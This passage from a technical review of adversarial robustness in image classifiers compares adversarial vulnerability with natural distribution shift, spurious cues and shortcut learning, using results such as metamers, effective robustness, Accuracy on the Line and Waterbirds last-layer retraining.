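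Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help. But robustness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised one version's metamers much more often. A network can therefore become less sensitive to small perturbations and still ignore differences that matter to people.

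Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and metamers that people found difficult were usually difficult for other networks too. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are specific to one network. This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that networks share brittle features, because the metamers began as noise, and there is less reason to expect networks trained on photographs to agree on images that start that way. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, started from photographs and changed them to match a standard network's activations. A new network trained on the resulting images learned to classify real pictures.

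### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Robust networks also differ from people when there is no perturbation budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks strongly disagree. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

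The four networks matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matched it. The result is still informative because people largely agreed with one another, and no network was consistently closer to their answers than the others.

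A fairer comparison is with seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

### The best robust accuracy and the human ceiling

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has changed little since 2024. The 98 leaderboard models that Bunzel examined in July 2026 all date from 2024 or earlier, and the best reached 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, and they reported 73.71%. Reznik and colleagues used four networks to make their pictures, and the strongest scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255.

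In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas for how robustness improves with network size, data and image quality. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used.

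Three members of the research team judged the attacked images that this model got wrong, and on average they classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have classified the rest of the test set correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. Their errors were partly due to the attack, since they did much better on the same pictures before it. For 39% of the images classed as invalid, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes enough to change what people see in a small picture.

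This limit on human accuracy depends on the network attacked as well as on CIFAR-10. The attacks targeted a highly robust network, and attacks on such networks tend to produce changes that people can see. People would probably be much more accurate on images from attacks on a standard network, so the close match between their 90.46% accuracy and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. The figure also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

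Invalid images explain only a small part of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the raters' answers to decide which images were valid. Even so, the network fails on 1,902 attacked images whose original label at least some raters could recognise.

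## Evidence from natural distribution shift

The off-manifold explanation includes the claim that models fail on new photographs because they rely on the same patterns that attackers exploit. If so, making a network robust to attacks should also help when the camera, place or background changes. Adversarial training protects a network against some distribution shifts, but few of them are natural.

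### Which shifts robustness covers

Suppose the data distribution D changes to D′ because every image moves by at most ε while its label stays the same. The worst average loss over all such distributions equals the average loss under the worst attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]=\max_{D':\,W_\infty(D,D')\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

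The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ between D and D′ is the smallest distance r such that D can be turned into D′ without moving any image further than r. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states this identity for labelled data, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. Replacing every image with its worst allowed version produces one allowed D′, so the right side is at least as large as the left. It can't be larger, because in every allowed D′ each image has moved at most ε, so its loss is at most the worst loss within ε of the original image.

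A network with a true robust accuracy of 70% is therefore at least 70% accurate on every distribution within that distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a general form of the identity to connect adversarial training with methods that prepare a model for the worst distribution near the training distribution.

Most natural shifts fall outside this set. Brightening a photograph by 10 levels out of 255 exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8, and replacing the water behind a mallard with snow changes most pixels by far more. A shift can also change how often things occur together. If 5% of the birds in the training set stand on an unusual background and 50% of those in the test set do, turning one set into the other means replacing the background behind almost half the birds. The identity guarantees nothing about such shifts. Adversarial training might still improve a network's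 handling of them as a side effect, but only experiments can show that.

### Errors in random noise

Random noise is a simple shift that usually goes far beyond the budget, yet it is closely related to adversarial examples. Suppose an image lies at a distance d from the boundary of a linear classifier, and noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and that part also has standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies are misclassified, then

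$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away.

They tested the formula on neural networks by finding the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then searching for the nearest error with PGD. Most images were close to the linear prediction, though individual images could deviate from it. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error at only 0.024.

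A related theorem holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For this bound to reach 0.5 with σ = 0.1, a network could misclassify only about three noisy copies in ten million. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, though.

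These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, since a network that misclassifies some noisy inputs should also have errors close to the original inputs. But they don't explain why the network is sensitive to noise. The linear formula is the same whether the weights are left over from random initialization or detect faint predictive patterns.

Testing on noisy images is also an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. The same check could be useful for the 60% robust accuracy that Haldar and colleagues reported after very long training. It can wrongly suggest that a defence has failed, because an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks without doing better on noisy images.

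Resistance to noise doesn't carry over to every corruption. Adversarial training and noise training both improved average accuracy across a set of corruptions, but both made networks worse on fog and low contrast. An ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on very noisy pictures, but only 10% accurate when the same kind of pictures had been saved as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, and no attacker was involved. This result is some of the best evidence that brittle patterns can cause failures in ordinary use, although the network's training was unusual and the pictures were already heavily corrupted.

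### New photographs of the same classes

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The natural shifts used only unedited images. They included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

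A model can do better on new photographs simply because it is a better classifier overall. To control for this, Taori and colleagues fitted the usual relation β between accuracy on the standard test set, acc₁, and accuracy on the shifted one, acc₂. They defined a model's *effective robustness* as

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_2-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

If models with 76% standard accuracy usually get 64% on the new photographs, one that gets 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

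Resistance to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness varied so little that a correlation near zero is not surprising, so this is not strong evidence against a common cause. Standard models followed the trend almost perfectly, and even the best of the more accurate models beat it by only 2.1 points. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts, with some exceptions.

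The clearest exception came from video tests, which scored each model on its worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained models beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. Small changes between frames are the natural shift most like an attack with a small budget, so this is where we would expect robustness to carry over. However, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the original frames. Compared with the standard network, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

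Results on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, are harder to explain. One adversarially trained network with an added denoising component beat the trend by 22.7 points and its standard version by 5.7 points. These images differ from ordinary photographs by far more than any small perturbation budget allows. They also often lack the usual surface texture, so a network that relies less on texture may have an advantage.

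Training on larger and more varied data sets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but its effect was inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 trend, while one trained on about 300 times as many images as usual scored 0.23 points below it. Changing the number of images per class in ordinary ImageNet training changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

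Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) tested larger changes to a scene in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*. They used a language model to add details to a caption, such as "against a blurred pond background". An image generator then drew the scene, and an object detector checked that the labelled object was still there. They kept whichever picture was hardest for a ResNet-50, then repeated the process up to three times. Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and about 23% for vision-language models answering questions. Neither adversarial training nor two methods designed for natural shifts gave a ResNet-50 a significant advantage.

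Plain generated pictures of the same classes lowered accuracy by at most 1%, so the synthetic style wasn't the main problem. But the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary use because the test pictures were chosen to be hard. Some may also have been unfair tests. In a sample of 699 generated pictures, people couldn't find the labelled object in 79 that the detector had accepted, and choosing the hardest pictures probably favours such cases. Another common edit added a hot-air balloon, and a classifier that can give only one label may be marked wrong for correctly naming the balloon.

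### Accuracy before and after a shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, including simple ones such as nearest neighbours. When each model's accuracy after a shift was plotted against its accuracy before the shift, with both on a probit (Φ⁻¹) scale, the points usually lay close to a straight line. The linear fit had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years.

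They explain this with two normally distributed classes in d dimensions. The shift changes the class mean from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation σ by γ. For a linear classifier with weights θ scaled to length one, accuracy after the shift is given by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^{\top}\Delta .$$

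In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights, so the last term is tiny and the models fall on a line. With α/γ = 0.7, β/(γσ) = 2 and d = 3,072, a classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift typically gets between 87% and 88% after it. If an attacker instead points a Δ of the same size directly against the weights, accuracy drops to about 20%.

A new camera or location changes many things, but not specifically in the direction a particular network is most sensitive to. This is a good reason to expect that a network can have natural robustness without adversarial robustness, or the reverse.

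One of the exceptions supports this reading. R² fell to 0.44 when the shift consisted of independent noise in every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, but was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as real photographs. Independent noise has much more of its strength in directions in which photographs barely vary, and networks with similar ordinary accuracy evidently differ in how they respond to changes in those directions. An ordinary test set reveals little about this sensitivity, as the off-manifold explanation would predict.

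The pattern failed in another way on tissue slides from a new hospital. Networks with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals had anywhere from 50% to 95% accuracy on the new ones, which differed mainly in staining and imaging. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that networks that do better on the training distribution can even do worse after the shift. This happened when many training labels were wrong and a spurious feature, such as a digit's colour, also predicted the label. In the satellite photographs, stopping training before the network fitted the wrong labels restored the usual trend. Fitting wrong labels was also harmful in Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, but there it made the network sensitive to tiny changes.

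A single accuracy score may be an even poorer guide for vision-language models. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked 18 such models whether particular objects were in a photograph. The models' ranking on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to their ranking on questions about absent objects that the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15).

They then measured each model's reliance on a cue directly. To test scene context, they erased an object, left its usual companions in place and asked whether it was there. They subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, which controls for any general effect of the editing. Their prediction for a model's error in a new setting is

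$$\text{error}=\text{error on source questions}+\sum_j R_j\,d_j ,$$

where Rⱼ is the model's reliance on cue j and dⱼ is the share of new questions on which that cue misleads. Reliance on pasted words predicted which models real stickers would fool, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models that they hadn't used to design the score. In tests planned in advance, choosing a model by this score reduced error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two collections where most questions were misleading, but it did not help on a third.

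Across the 18 models, reliance on written text did not clearly predict reliance on scene context (rank correlation −0.34, confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20). With so few models, a moderate relation in either direction remains possible, but there is no sign of a single general tendency to follow misleading cues. If reliance on one visible cue doesn't predict reliance on another, we have less reason to assume that reliance on visible cues predicts reliance on invisible patterns.

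### Adversarial training can favour the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make reliance on spurious features worse. They start with a linear model that predicts a number Y from the features X with weights θ. Under the worst attack, its squared error is

$$\big(|Y-\theta^{\top}X|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2 .$$

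The norm q depends on how the attack is limited. ‖θ‖_q is the ordinary length of the weight vector for an L2 attack and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an L∞ attack.

Suppose a core feature equals the label Y and a spurious feature almost always does too. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each. The predictions are nearly the same, but splitting the weight reduces the length of the weight vector from 1 to 0.71, so an L2 attacker can do less damage. Splitting doesn't help against an L∞ attacker, because the weights sum to 1 either way. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of one-third on it is enough, and relying on it also protects against L∞ attacks. A snowy background might be such a feature, because it covers many pixels and a small perturbation can't hide it.

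Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against L2 attacks and ten against L∞ attacks, on pictures with swapped backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy each network lost when the new background came from a random class instead of the same class. Nine of the L2 networks and five of the L∞ networks lost more than the standard network. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

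They also found that the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks. This is weaker evidence because less accurate networks may keep a smaller share of their accuracy on ObjectNet however they were trained, and the ratio, unlike effective robustness, doesn't control for that.

Moayeri and colleagues separated the two problems more directly by tinting CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green so that the tint predicted the class. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the same correlation. The gap in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gap on clean pictures. A spurious feature can therefore make a network less vulnerable to attack, even though relying on it would cause errors if the correlation changed.

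Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the trade-off doesn't always occur. They modelled one core and one spurious feature as normally distributed and varied how well each separated the classes. Training on L∞ perturbations could reduce the harm from the spurious feature if that feature was moderately correlated with the label, or if the core feature was easier to learn. L2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit. These findings help explain why the results for L∞ networks are mixed, but they can't predict what will happen with photographs because the experiments used linear classifiers on two-dimensional artificial data.

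### Hospital marks and other shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularised the term *shortcut learning* in a 2020 paper. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes shortcut learning as learning rules that exploit spurious correlations instead of the intended logic, and compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues.

The standard medical example is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Later papers describe the study as showing that such networks can rely on metal tokens and other hospital-specific marks in the images, and then do badly at new hospitals.

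A hypothetical example shows why training rewards relying on the token. Suppose half the X-rays come from a hospital that uses a token, where 80% of patients have pneumonia. The other half come from a hospital that uses no token, where 10% do. A network that looks only for the token is right 85% of the time. A test set from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, but at a third hospital that uses no tokens, the network would classify every patient as healthy.

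Like the snow behind the mallard, the token is visible, and a small adversarial perturbation would not remove it.

Vision-language models can take shortcuts that don't involve the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that a model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray question-answering test without access to any images. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers, so a high score on such a test is little evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

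Visual shortcuts also persist in these models, despite their much more varied training data. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that removing spurious cues made models worse at recognising objects, and that adding such cues could make the models report absent objects more than ten times as often.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 questions with misleading cues, such as an umbrella in a picture of sunny weather. None of the 15 models they tested got more than 37.9% right, less than the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models got 64% to 85% right. The gap overstates how often cues cause errors, because the researchers chose the questions from those GPT-4o had answered wrongly.

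Yang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on generated pictures with misleading cues. Accuracy on cues the model hadn't seen rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. They conclude that the model learned to ignore shortcuts and pay attention to the whole scene. It may also have learned a simpler rule, to avoid the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in every training example. This rule would help with new misleading cues and hurt on ordinary questions.

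### Waterbirds and the last layer

A network that follows a spurious cue may still have learned the right feature. The usual test is Waterbirds, a data set of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds are on a matching background, but only half of the test birds are.

Suppose a network's second-to-last layer contains two signals. One identifies the kind of bird correctly 90% of the time, and the other always identifies the background, which matches the kind of bird in 95% of training images. If the signals' errors are independent, the best last layer weights each signal by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is log 9 ≈ 2.2 for the bird and log 19 ≈ 2.9 for the background. When the two disagree, the network follows the background signal, so it classifies a bird correctly exactly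 when the background matches.

If we retrain only the last layer on pictures in which half the birds of each kind are on each background, both kinds are equally likely to appear on a given background, so the background's weight falls to log 1 = 0. The network then classifies 90% of the birds correctly on either background, although its earlier layers have not changed.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this method in 2022, in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Moayeri and colleagues summarise the finding as evidence that a network still learns the core features in ordinary training, even when it relies more on the spurious ones. The problem is then partly how the network weights its features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where thousands of weak features together outweigh a strong one.

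Moayeri and colleagues used Waterbirds to compare their 20 robust networks with a standard one. They kept the robust networks' earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the standard network did. Adversarial training may have strengthened the background signal, but it could also have made the birds harder to tell apart. In the example above, a weaker bird signal would also let the background determine the prediction.

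A method that works on Waterbirds may not work in general. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one such benchmark often do poorly on another. Retraining the last layer also requires knowing the misleading cue, or at least having data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

### One problem or two?

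In ordinary training, models learn to use both invisible brittle patterns and visible spurious cues because both help predict the label. The remedies for the two differ because they fail in different ways. An attacker can reverse a brittle pattern with a tiny change to one picture, while a spurious cue usually fails because the new pictures combine objects and surroundings differently.

| Intervention | Small adversarial changes | Natural shifts and visible cues |
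|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Large improvement | Helps with neighbouring video frames and some artwork, but can increase reliance on backgrounds |
| Training on random noise | Moderate improvement | Helps with noisy pictures, hurts with fog and low contrast |
| More data from the same distribution | Little effect with standard training | Higher accuracy, but no improvement beyond the usual trend |
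| Larger and more varied data | Helps when combined with adversarial training | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | No clear reason to expect any | Reduces reliance on the cue that was balanced |

Retraining the last layer is unlikely to stop small attacks because the earlier layers would remain just as sensitive. Even retraining it on adversarial examples would help only if those layers also contained features that the attack couldn't change much.

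The claim that reliance on the same patterns causes both kinds of failure is therefore mostly unsupported. It is plausible for small natural changes, such as differences between video frames or the effects of image compression. For changes of background, the evidence is against it, because making a network robust to small perturbations often makes it rely more on the background.
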